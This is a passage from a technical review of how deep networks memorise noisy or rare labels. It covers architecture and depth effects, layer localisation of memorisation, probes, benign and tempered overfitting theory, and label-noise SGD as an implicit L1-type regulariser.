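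All of these networks fitted their noisy targets closely, so the benefit of depth depended on the pattern they had to learn. For a product of two inputs, the theory of very wide networks whose weights barely move during training predicts that error rises with depth, but in the trained networks it fell. These experiments used numerical targets with Gaussian noise, so the result may not carry over exactly to wrong class labels.

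### Matching the architecture to the task

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, give a more general account. They split a network into modules and a target function into matching parts, then ask how many examples each module needs to learn its part. The largest of these numbers measures how well the network aligns with the function, with a smaller number meaning closer alignment. They hypothesise that a network resists label noise better when it aligns with the true pattern, and worse when it aligns with the errors.

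Three networks were trained on CIFAR-10 until each fitted nearly all its noisy labels. The new labels came from all ten classes, so some could match the originals. The first row of the table gives the share of labels that remained correct, and the other rows give clean test accuracy.

| | 20% replaced | 50% replaced | 80% replaced | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct training labels | 82% | 55% | 28% | 19% |
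| Dense, 4 layers | 51.8% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
| Convolutional, 9 layers | 80.9% | 55.7% | 27.5% | 17.1% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 84.4% | 58.5% | 27.3% | 17.2% |

The accuracy of both convolutional networks stayed within 3.5 points of the share of correct labels, much like that of the nearest-neighbour copier. Going from 9 to 18 layers also changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points, even though the two networks differ in more than depth. The dense network was much less accurate at low noise rates but slightly more accurate at high ones.

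The ranking changed completely on a second task with the same photographs. Li, Zhang and colleagues coloured one pixel pink in each image and made its location the label. With 80% of the labels replaced at random, the dense network reached 97.6% test accuracy, while the nine-layer convolutional network reached only 10.2%, which is chance. A dense layer suits this task because it has separate weights for each position, and the dense network needed far fewer examples to learn the rule.

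When the wrong labels followed a pattern, a network whose architecture was aligned with that pattern did worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced 75% of the pixel labels with the class of the original photograph, which convolutional networks learn easily. The dense network reached 60.2% and the convolutional network 27.0%.

They proved their hypothesis only for a simplified case, in which the true label is a linear function of some features h(x) and the wrong label is another function of the same features. This case includes pair-flip noise, because the wrong label depends only on the true class, but excludes errors unrelated to the image.

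### Why depth is hard to isolate

Adding a layer changes several other things as well:

- **The number of parameters.** Beyond 34 layers, Nichani and colleagues added blocks only to the third stage. At the largest width, going from 34 to 100 layers roughly triples the number of weights, from about 21 million to 60 million. They also found that larger filters raised test loss at a fixed depth, so part of the effect may come from size.
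- **The width.** Mori and Ueda avoided extra parameters but had to narrow the layers.
- **How well the network trains.** Signals and gradients pass through more layers, so the starting weights matter more. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied how sensitive networks are to small changes in their inputs. When the weights barely move during training, depth reduced this sensitivity with one standard initialisation and increased it with two others.
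- **The shortcuts.** A block with a shortcut can pass its input through almost unchanged, so a network with 100 layers may behave like a shallower one.
- **The penalty.** Under an L2 penalty, a weight that is a product of more factors faces a stronger pull towards sparsity, so the same λ favours different solutions at different depths.

None of these experiments varied depth, noise rate and penalty strength together. Kubo and colleagues compared three depths under label noise, but their networks also differed in width. A proper test would train networks of several depths with the same parameter count, tune the L1 and L2 penalties separately for each depth and noise rate, and report both the memorised fraction and clean test accuracy.

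### Which layers hold the wrong labels?

Researchers can also look for the layers responsible for memorising within a single trained network. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained several convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 after shuffling some of the labels. At each layer, they treated the activations of 50 images from each class as a cloud of points and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the clouds. Compact clouds with few dimensions are easier to separate.

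At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the wrongly labelled images formed separable clouds when grouped by their true classes, but not when grouped by the labels used in training. By the end of training, the groups based on training labels had become separable in the last few layers, where the true classes had started to mix. The early layers had hardly changed.

Stephenson and colleagues reset the weights of one layer at a time to their values at an earlier epoch. In VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, resetting only the last convolutional layer recovered more than 90% of the test accuracy that early stopping would have given. This suggested that memorisation happens mostly in late layers.

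In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on image sets with 10% of the labels wrong, then reset individual layers. Resetting the final layers had little effect on the memorised labels, and the layers that mattered most differed between architectures.

Next, they reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the wrongly labelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had not been trained on those images since its reset. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce the errors. If the wrong labels disappear, however, this does not show that the retrained layer had stored them, because retraining may have found a different solution.

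Maini and colleagues also switched off channels one by one until the prediction for a chosen image changed. This took 5.1 channels on average for a wrongly labelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. These channels lay in similar layers for both kinds of image. Memorisation was therefore concentrated in a few channels per image, but those channels were spread over many layers.

This led to a way of confining the memorised labels. During training, some channels stay on for every image, and each image also has a few extra channels that it shares with only some of the others. Switching off all the extra channels after training on CIFAR-10 cut the memorised fraction from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, partly because the network had also memorised unusual images with correct labels.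 With ordinary dropout at a similar level, the memorised fraction was 99.5%.

The two sets of results come from different measurements. Stephenson and colleagues' clouds show where images become grouped by their wrong labels. An early layer can preserve the details that identify an image without grouping it by its wrong label, and a later layer can use those details. Noise rates, datasets and training lengths also differed. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, a study of language models fine-tuned on 12 classification tasks, likewise suggests that differences in set-up and definition may explain why the earlier work it surveyed in 2024 reached no consensus.

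### True classes inside a network that memorised

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. If it can predict the true classes, the layer still contains information about them, even if the network's own output is wrong.

Ketha and Ramaswamy built such a probe in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, using the same noisy labels as the network. For each label, they collect the activations of all training images with that label, including mislabelled ones, and find the directions that account for 99% of the variation in those activations. The probe assigns a new image to the label whose directions form the smallest angle with the image's activations.

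With 80% of the labels replaced, a dense network trained on MNIST reached 34% test accuracy, but a probe on its later layers reached over 80%. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 25% and about 75%. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced, however, even a probe on the best layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the network itself.

The probe can succeed because it pools many labels. When 80% of MNIST labels are redrawn from all ten digits, about 28% of the images labelled 3 really are 3s, compared with 8% for each other digit. The 3s therefore have the most influence on the directions for that label, just as the correct label gets the most votes among many neighbours. Standard probes such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours gave broadly similar accuracy.

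Good probe accuracy does not prove that training created the useful features. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), the probe beat chance even on untrained networks. At high noise rates, early layers of an untrained ResNet18 gave better probe accuracy than the trained network achieved at its best epoch. The images already contain the information the probe uses, and a wide random layer can preserve it.

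Changes in probe accuracy during training are more informative. In most networks, probe accuracy rose with the network's own accuracy and then fell less than the network's did. Ketha and Ramaswamy also designed a linear probe and copied its weights into the network's last layer. In many cases this improved test accuracy without further training. In those networks, the features could still classify new images, but the last layer used them poorly.

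This is compatible with Maini and colleagues' finding that a retrained last layer still reproduces wrong labels. They tested the wrongly labelled training images, while Ketha and Ramaswamy measured accuracy on new images. A network can move particular training images towards their wrong classes while new images stay closer to their true classes, as Kubo and colleagues saw in their larger networks.

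### Measuring memorisation with random labels

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measure memorisation without corrupting the network's training labels. They give each training image a second, random label that stays fixed throughout training. A small extra classifier, called a head, learns to predict this label from one layer's activations. The head's training does not affect the rest of the network.

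Since the second label has nothing to do with the image, the head can predict it only if the activations distinguish individual images. On ImageNet, with random labels drawn from 100,000 possibilities, a head on the last layer of a vision transformer predicted about 70% of the labels correctly. Heads on the first layer predicted almost none, and accuracy rose with depth. A head trained on an untrained network also failed, so training must have made individual images easier to tell apart.

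In RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that Becker and colleagues fine-tuned to classify questions, the heads' accuracy instead peaked at the seventh of 12 layers and then fell. Individual examples are therefore not always easiest to distinguish in the last layers.

Becker and colleagues turned the measurement into a penalty that grows as the head becomes more confident of the right random label. To reduce the penalty, the network has to make individual images harder to distinguish. Applying it to the last layer of the ImageNet transformer raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when they redrew the random labels every epoch, which suggests that it came from reducing memorisation. The same penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

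Penalising the last layer also moved some of the memorisation to earlier layers. As the last layer's head became less accurate, the heads on layers 2 to 6 became more accurate. Penalising all 12 layers prevented this shift but did not improve test accuracy. Penalising only layer 8 helped about as much as penalising the last layer, although the heads' accuracy quickly recovered in the layers after it.

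With 10% of the ImageNet labels wrong, the penalty reduced the memorised fraction while accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. Strong weight decay across the network brought the memorised fraction close to zero, a much larger effect than in the MNIST experiments. The transformer had only 90 epochs to fit about 128,000 wrong labels, which may have made memorisation easier to prevent.

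### Different penalties for different layers

Maini and colleagues warn against relying on a stronger penalty in the last layers to limit memorisation. This would be an obvious remedy if memorisation happened only there, but the layers they tested could substitute for one another. The shift towards earlier layers in Becker and colleagues' experiment supports the warning.

Weight penalties have a further limitation. In a ReLU network without biases, we can multiply each layer's weights by a positive number without changing the output, as long as these numbers multiply to one. Suppose layer l has weights Wₗ and L2 strength λₗ, and let λ̄ be the geometric mean of all the strengths. If we write Wₗ = √(λ̄/λₗ) Vₗ, the scaling factors multiply to one, so the weights V compute the same function. The penalty becomes

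½ Σ λₗ‖Wₗ‖² = (λ̄/2) Σ ‖Vₗ‖²

Strengths of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.1 in a three-layer network therefore favour the same functions as a strength of 0.001 in every layer. The same argument works for L1 with the factor λ̄/λₗ. If one layer has no penalty, the others can shrink while that layer grows, so the total penalty can approach zero without changing any prediction.

This result concerns the minimum of the penalised loss. Setting a different penalty strength for each layer can still affect how training reaches that minimum, and Yilmaz and Heckel improved a two-layer network by penalising its second layer more heavily. Combining an L1 penalty in one layer with an L2 penalty in another also changes which functions the penalty favours. But a larger L2 strength in the last layer does not, by itself, make that layer less able to memorise.

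## When is fitting wrong labels harmless, and when is memorising useful?

A network that has memorised wrong labels can still predict well if each wrong label changes the network's output only for inputs very close to that training example. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the true label is always +1, and 200 of 1,000 training labels are wrong. A classifier can fit all 200 wrong labels by predicting −1 within a distance r of each wrongly labelled example and +1 everywhere else. Its error rate on new inputs is at most 200 × 2r, which is 0.4% for r = 0.00001.

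The nearest-neighbour classifier's spikes are much wider. Each reaches halfway to the neighbouring examples, so the classifier's error stays near 20% however many examples there are. Narrow spikes are easier to achieve in many dimensions, because halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2^d, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions.

### Hiding noise in weak directions

In linear regression, the equivalent of a narrow spike is a large number of weak directions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm solution can fit every noisy target and still predict almost as well as possible. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after removing the k strongest:

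r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)/v_{k+1}

R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)²/(v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal their number. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant above 1. If k* is larger than a certain fraction of n, noise of variance σ² adds at least a constant multiple of σ² to the expected error. Otherwise it adds, up to constant factors,

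σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the error from the noise that the model stores in the weak directions. Recovering the signal also requires r₀ to be small compared with n. The theorem assumes that the inputs are linear mixtures of independent components without heavy tails.

Suppose we have 1,000 examples whose inputs vary along ten directions with variance 1 and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Each group's variances add up to 10 and the largest variance is 1, so r₀ is 20. If b is below 1,000, k* is 10 and R₁₀ is a million, and the noise adds about σ²(0.01 + 0.001) to the test error.

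The weak directions act like a ridge penalty here. The weak part of an input has an inner product of about 10 with itself and typically about 0.01 with the weak part of a different input. The weak directions therefore add about 10 to each example's similarity to itself and almost nothing to its similarity to other examples, which is what ridge regression does with λ = 10. The strong directions have s² of about 1,000, so the model fits 99% of the signal along them. The weak directions fit the rest of each label, with almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

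Suppose the variances fall as 1/k² and never reach zero. Then r_k is only slightly larger than k, so k* is about bn, which is more than the number of examples. Fitting the noise never becomes harmless, however much data there is. Among infinite spectra of the form 1/(k^α (ln(k + 1))^β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 make it harmless. Many more spectra do so when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n.

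Having many weak directions isn't enough if there are no strong ones. In the earlier least-squares example with 1,000 equally strong features and 100 examples, r₀ is 1,000, ten times the number of examples. The noise did little damage, but the model lost 90% of the signal.

Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly cover deep networks. The theorem assumes that the features are mixtures of independent components. A very wide network whose weights barely move is linear in its features, but those features do not meet this assumption.

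### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Real datasets usually grow while the number of inputs per example stays fixed. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues classify learning methods by what happens to their test error as the dataset grows without limit in this way. The last column of the table gives their results for kernel regression without a penalty, where i numbers the kernel's eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

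| Class | Regression error | Classification error | Kernel eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Best possible | Best possible | 1/(i (log i)^α), α > 1 |
| Tempered | Worse, but finite | Between best possible and chance | 1/i^α, α > 1 |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | Chance | 1/i^(log i), or faster decay |

These results rely on an approximation from statistical physics that closely matches experiments. A kernel model with ridge penalty λ learns a share Lᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + κ) of the direction with eigenvalue vᵢ, where κ solves

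ΣLᵢ + λ/κ = n

As the data grow, the squared error on noisy targets approaches

σ²n/(n − ΣLᵢ²)

Without a penalty, the shares add up to n. If the eigenvalues are 1/i^α, the squares of the shares add up to (1 − 1/α)n, so the test error tends to ασ². Noise in the test targets accounts for σ² of this error, and memorised training noise accounts for the other (α − 1)σ².

The kernel of a very wide dense ReLU network has α = 1 + 1/d for inputs in d dimensions, so memorised noise adds σ²/d, which is σ² in one dimension and 0.1σ² in ten. The Laplace kernel, which compares inputs by e^(−distance), has the same α. The Gaussian kernel compares them by e^(−distance²), and its eigenvalues fall so fast that overfitting is catastrophic.

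Any fixed λ above zero makes all of these kernels benign. As n grows, the term λ/κ accounts for almost all of n, so the shares sum to a vanishing fraction of it and the error tends to σ². The model no longer fits every label, so this is not a case of harmless memorising. Early stopping should have a similar effect in very wide networks.

Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide 28-layer ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped up to half of the training labels and trained on 5,000 to 40,000 images until the network fitted every label. Clean test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and extra data did not bring it to zero. Networks that fitted every label also had persistent errors on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. By contrast, networks stopped at the best epoch came close to benign behaviour as the training set grew.

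A much simpler task gave the same result. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and all had the same true label. A three-layer dense network that fitted a few flipped labels still predicted the wrong class for some new points.

The kernel results suggest that standard networks were tempered because wide ReLU networks tend to have power-law eigenvalues and more data does not increase the dimension of the inputs. But the kernel theory leaves out how deep networks change their features during training. The classes are also defined by a limit that no experiment reaches, so a slow decline beyond 40,000 images remains possible. Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network, with 66% accuracy at 40% noise, also looks tempered, though its class cannot be determined from one dataset size.

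### Networks in high dimensions

In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) proved that a trained network can overfit benignly if its inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples. Their network has one hidden layer of any width and a smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs. They train the first layer by gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. The inputs form two clusters centred at μ and −μ, and at most a small constant fraction η of the labels is wrong.

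With n examples in p dimensions, p must be at least a constant times n² log n and at least a constant times n‖μ‖². Under these conditions and some milder ones, the network fits every training label, and with high probability its error on noisy test labels is at most

η + 2e^(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp))

where C is a constant. The first term comes from the noise in the test labels, and only the second is the network's own error.

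A linear classifier can fit wrong labels and still classify new inputs well. One such classifier multiplies each training input by its label (+1 or −1), adds up the results to get w, and classifies an input x by the sign of w·x. Suppose there are 100 training examples in a million dimensions, the class means are μ and −μ with ‖μ‖² = 1,000, each dimension has random variation of variance 1, and 20% of the labels are wrong. When x is a wrongly labelled training example, its own term in the sum contributes about 1,000,000 towards the wrong label. The other examples contribute only about 0.6 × 100 × 1,000 = 60,000 towards the true one, so the classifier reproduces the error. A new input has no term of its own in the sum, so it gets about 60,000 towards its true class, with a random variation of about 10,000, and the classifier is almost always right.

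Real image datasets are far from this regime. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n² log n is about 27 billion, but each image has only 3,072 numbers.

### From one dimension to many

In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023) analysed how the number of input dimensions changes the effect of fitting wrong labels. They used the task in which the true label is always +1 and each training label flips with probability p. After a two-layer ReLU network has fitted every label, further training on the logistic loss moves the direction of its weights towards that of a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the smallest weights with a margin of at least 1. The margin is the network's smallest output in favour of a training label.

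In one dimension, every such solution is tempered. With enough data, its clean test error lies between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p. The lower bound holds because wherever five neighbouring examples all have the wrong label, the network's output must be negative somewhere between them. Under the stronger assumption that training reaches a local minimum of the weight norm, the error is proportional to p.

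The preference for small weights helps explain why the spikes are not narrow. In one dimension, a narrow spike has steep slopes, which require large weights. If the output runs in a straight line from +1 at one example to −1 at a wrongly labelled neighbour, it crosses zero halfway between them. The network then makes the same mistakes as the nearest-neighbour classifier.

On a high-dimensional sphere, a solution with close to the smallest possible weights is benign if the dimension grows fast enough with the number of examples. Both results hold for any network wide enough to fit its labels. But Kornowski and colleagues proved that overfitting can become catastrophic without additive constants in the hidden layer. In their experiments at intermediate dimensions, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign.

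### Small networks and random ones

The theorems so far concern shallow networks. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, studied deep networks with binary inputs, weights and activations, whose true labels come from a fixed smaller network. They considered the network with the fewest weights that fits every training label. To fit N examples with a fraction ε of the labels flipped, it needs at most about N·H(ε) weights on top of those for the rule, where

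H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

A counting argument then limits its error. There are about 2^(N·H(ε)) networks of this size. One with error L on noisy labels fits all N training examples by luck with probability (1 − L)^N. The expected number of lucky networks is therefore about

[2^H(ε) (1 − L)]^N

which vanishes for large N once L exceeds 1 − 2^(−H(ε)). At 10% noise this limit is 28%. For errors unrelated to the input, Harel and colleagues proved that the error on noisy labels is close to 2ε(1 − ε), or 18%. This corresponds to a clean error of 10%, exactly that of the single nearest neighbour. For 50 binary inputs, the theory applies to training sets of very roughly 10,000 to 30 million examples, so it covers the middle ground between low and high dimensions.

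A large network chosen at random from all those that fit the data does almost as well. An enormous number of weight settings make a large network compute the same function as a small one, because most of the extra weights can take any value without affecting the output. The functions that small networks can compute therefore make up a large share of the possible choices.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended this idea to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. They assume that a network of width w and depth d approximates the true function, and that an adversary changes m of the n training targets by a limited amount. They then draw a network of width W and depth D uniformly from all those that fit every target to a given precision. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which it misses the true value by more than that precision is at most of order

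W(wD + m)d/n

up to logarithmic factors. The proof builds one suitable network by adding narrow bumps to the small one, each covering a single corrupted example, and then counts the large networks that behave almost identically. The randomly drawn network need not contain such bumps itself.

If the number of corrupted targets grows more slowly than n, the bound tends to zero. If a fixed share ε is corrupted, the bound is at least of order Wε, which reaches 1 for a width of 20 and 5% corruption. The logarithmic factors also grow with n, so the bound eventually becomes useless however small ε is. The result shows that an optimiser is not always necessary for good generalisation, but it is of little use for wide networks with many wrong labels.

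### Rare but correct examples

In 2020 Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising can be necessary for the best accuracy when the data contain many rare types of example. If a type appears only once in the training set, the learner has only that label to learn from. A learner that ignores it will probably misclassify later examples of that type too.

Suppose 20% of all images are spread evenly over 10,000 rare types, and the training set has 50,000 images. Each rare type appears once on average. About 37% of the types, or 3,680, appear exactly once, and together they make up 7.4% of new images. Suppose also that one correctly labelled example is enough to recognise other images of its type. A learner that doesn't fit these single examples, and guesses among ten classes when it sees new images of their types, loses 6.6 percentage points of accuracy.

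The training set does not show whether an odd example will be followed by others like it. If none follow, memorising it does not affect accuracy. The most accurate learner therefore fits all such examples, including many that turn out to be useless. This argument depends on a long tail of rare types. If the rare types were a thousand times rarer, a training set of the same size would contain few of them, and memorising those few would hardly affect accuracy.

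### Rules and facts

Some labels are worth memorising even if they never help with a new input. For example, a language model has to memorise the capital of France because it does not follow from a rule. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this kind of label in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. As in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's study of early stopping, a fraction ε of the training labels are coin flips and the rest follow a linear rule. Here the coin flips represent facts, and the learner must reproduce them as well as learn the rule.

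The kernel has the same two parts as before, μ₁² for the rule and μ⋆² for single examples. With the squared loss, the penalty that gives the lowest error on the rule is

λ = μ₁²[π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1] − μ⋆²

or zero if this is negative. For predictions on new inputs, only the sum λ + μ⋆² matters, because both terms limit how closely the linear part fits the training labels. They have opposite effects on the facts. The μ⋆² part stores whatever the linear part leaves unfitted, while λ leaves it out of the model.

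The next table gives solutions of their equations when 20% of the training examples are facts and there are four training examples per input dimension. A learner that stored nothing about the facts would get half of them wrong.

| Kernel | Rule error, no penalty | Facts missed, no penalty | Rule error, best λ | Facts missed, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, μ⋆ = 0 | 19.4% | 33% | 18.6% | 35% |
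| S-shaped activation (erf) | 19.2% | 0% | 18.6% | 29% |
| ReLU | 18.9% | 0% | 18.6% | 12% |
| μ⋆ = 1.21μ₁ | 18.6% | 0% | 18.6% | 0% |
| μ⋆ = 2μ₁ | 19.0% | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |

The linear model cannot both learn the rule and store the facts at any penalty strength λ. Every kernel with a μ⋆ part can store all the facts, and the fourth kernel does so without losing accuracy on the rule. For the erf kernel, tuning λ improves accuracy on the rule by only 0.6 points but makes the model miss 29% of the facts. Someone who chose λ by test accuracy would not notice the missed facts, because the test set contains none.

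The hinge loss, which ignores examples that are already correct by a fixed margin, behaves similarly, but no kernel reaches both optima exactly. With the squared loss, the error on the rule falls as 1/√(n/d) for every kernel and penalty, where n/d is the number of examples per dimension. The best possible learner's error falls faster, as d/n, and Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that rate while also storing the facts.

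They also tested networks on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs mixed with 1,228 randomly labelled automobiles, a setup similar to the early-stopping study's. They trained convolutional networks without weight decay, froze every layer except the last, and refitted the last layer with a range of L2 strengths. With a random, untrained two-layer network, the refitted network failed to fit many of the automobile labels at the L2 strength that was best for new cats and dogs. It missed fewer when the two layers had been trained. A trained four-layer network fitted every automobile label at its best strength.

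The four-layer network also differed in width and normalisation, so depth may not be the cause. Applying weight decay to all layers during training gave results in the same direction, but several networks had not finished training.

### A penalty cannot tell an exception from an error

The facts in this model are indistinguishable from label noise during training, because the inputs and labels alone look like a linear rule with a fraction ε/2 of its labels flipped. A weight penalty therefore affects both in the same way, and whether forgetting them is good depends on what the labels are for.

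Suppose a share e of all examples are true exceptions to a two-class rule, and a share ρ of labels are wrong at random. An isolated training label that contradicts the rule is either a correctly labelled exception, with frequency e(1 − ρ), or a wrongly labelled ordinary example, with frequency (1 − e)ρ. The first is more likely exactly when e > ρ. With 1% exceptions and 0.5% errors, two thirds of the contradicting labels are correct, so a strong weight penalty mostly removes useful information. If the error rate rises to 20%, only 4% of the contradicting labels are correct, and the same penalty mostly removes mistakes.

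The width of the spike also matters. A very narrow spike makes a wrong label harmless and is enough to store a fact about one input. But it doesn't help with new members of a rare type, because they fall outside it. To gain the accuracy that Feldman describes, the network has to extend a single label to similar inputs, and if that label is wrong, the error spreads to them. A second opinion on the label or a few more examples of the same type would help distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a rare input, but a weight penalty provides neither.

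## Can label noise itself act as a regulariser?

If label errors change at every training step, a network cannot memorise them, but they keep its weights moving after it has fitted the correct labels. On average, the weights move towards solutions where the output is less sensitive to changes in them, so the noise acts like a penalty without an extra term in the loss.

### Why the weights keep moving

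Suppose a network with weights θ gives the output f(x) for an input x, and we train it on the squared loss with one example per step. Label noise changes the target y to y + ε, where ε is +σ or −σ with equal chance and takes a new value at every step. The update is

θ ← θ − η(f(x) − y − ε)∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. Without label noise, the updates vanish once f(x) = y for every training example, so training stops at the first solution it reaches. With label noise, each step still moves the weights by ησ∇f(x), forwards or backwards at random. Fixed errors resemble the noise-free case, because a network that has memorised them has nothing left to correct.

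In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues point out that training with fresh noise of this kind is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice, once with the target y + σ and once with y − σ. The errors in that dataset are fixed, but no network can fit both targets for the same input. Label errors therefore keep the weights moving whenever the network cannot fit them, and redrawing the errors is one way to prevent the network from fitting them.

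### From random steps to a penalty

Near a solution, the loss forms a valley whose floor is the set of weights that fit every label. The valley has some curvature h in each direction perpendicular to the floor, and these curvatures sum to the mean squared norm of the output's gradient, (1/n)Σ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².

Let δ be the displacement from the floor in one such direction. Each step multiplies δ by 1 − ηh and adds a random amount with variance η²σ²h. The variance V of δ settles where the two effects balance:

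V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²h, so V = ησ²/(2 − ηh) ≈ ησ²/2

Steeper directions have larger random steps but also a stronger restoring gradient, so V is nearly the same in all of them. A displacement δ raises the loss by hδ²/2. Adding up the directions, the fluctuations raise the average loss by

(ησ²/4) × (1/n)Σ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

This extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so the average gradient moves the weights along the valley floor towards the wider parts. With B examples per batch, the random steps partly cancel, so the penalty is B times weaker.

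Blanc and colleagues derived this penalty and proved that, under small label noise, a solution is stable only if it is a local minimum of the mean squared gradient among the weights that fit every label. Their analysis covers only small movements near one solution. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved that training comes close to a point where the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is almost zero. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) described the whole path that training takes through the weights that fit every label, in the limit of small learning rates.

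In an ordinary linear model, ∇f(x) is x, so the penalty is the same for every solution and has no effect. It does have an effect when the model has two trainable layers. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in one dimension. Without label noise, the fitted curves depended on the starting weights, but with label noise, ten random starts gave nearly the same simple curve made of straight segments.

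They also tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank five from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error soon reached zero with and without label noise, but test error reached zero only with label noise, and much later. In this problem the penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm, which also favours low-rank matrices in spectral weight decay.

### How the penalty becomes an L1 norm

Consider a linear model that builds each weight from two squares:

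f(x) = Σ(uⱼ² − vⱼ²)xⱼ, with wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ²

The slope of f is 2uⱼxⱼ with respect to uⱼ and −2vⱼxⱼ with respect to vⱼ, so its squared gradient is

‖∇f(x)‖² = 4Σxⱼ²(uⱼ² + vⱼ²)

Many pairs of uⱼ and vⱼ give the same wⱼ. The sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. If mⱼ is the average of xⱼ² over the training set, the smallest possible penalty for a given w is therefore

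(ησ²/4) × 4Σmⱼ|wⱼ| = ησ²Σmⱼ|wⱼ|

This is a weighted L1 norm, and it is the ordinary L1 norm if every feature is +1 or −1.

We can also follow individual training steps. Let r = f(x) − y − ε be the error on the noisy target. One step multiplies uⱼ by 1 − 2ηrxⱼ and vⱼ by 1 + 2ηrxⱼ, so it changes their product to

uⱼvⱼ × (1 − 4η²r²xⱼ²)

Label noise keeps r² near σ², so the product keeps shrinking until uⱼ or vⱼ is almost zero, whereas without noise r tends to zero and the shrinking stops. For η = 0.01, σ = 1 and features of ±1, each step removes 0.04% of the product, so reducing it to 1% of its starting value takes about 11,500 steps.

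Under gradient flow without label noise, the product keeps its starting value. According to earlier work that Li, Wang and Arora cite, training then leads to a solution with a small L1 norm if the starting weights are small, and to one with a small L2 norm if they are large. Label noise shrinks the product whatever its starting value, so training can reach the solution with a small L1 norm even from large weights.

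### Recovering a sparse pattern

Li, Wang and Arora used this preference to prove that label noise can recover a sparse pattern from few examples. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) had already proved a similar result for a simpler model with only the squares vⱼ². Both theorems assume the given targets are exact. The table compares their conditions for d features and k non-zero true weights. It omits constants and, for HaoChen and colleagues, logarithmic factors.

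| | HaoChen and colleagues | Li, Wang and Arora |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | k equal to 1, the rest 0 | Any k non-zero weights |
| Features | Gaussian | Gaussian or ±1 |
| Examples needed | k² | k ln d |
| Size of the label noise | At least τ²d², for starting weights of size τ | Any fixed size |
| Learning rate | Falls in three stages | Constant, below an unspecified limit |

When the model is linearised around large starting weights, plain gradient descent has an expected error of at least (1 − n/d)‖w‖², where n is the number of examples, d is the number of features and w is the vector of true weights. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, the expected error is at least 90% of ‖w‖². With label noise, the number of examples needed is a constant times k ln d, where k is the number of non-zero weights in w. If k is 10, k ln d is about 92, so training with label noise needs far fewer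 examples than plain gradient descent unless the constant is large.

We can learn little about practical settings from the theorems. For 1,000 features and starting weights of 1, HaoChen and colleagues' condition requires label noise of about a million, although the true targets are sums of only k standard normal numbers. Li, Wang and Arora avoid this condition, but their theorem needs T/η² steps for some unspecified T.

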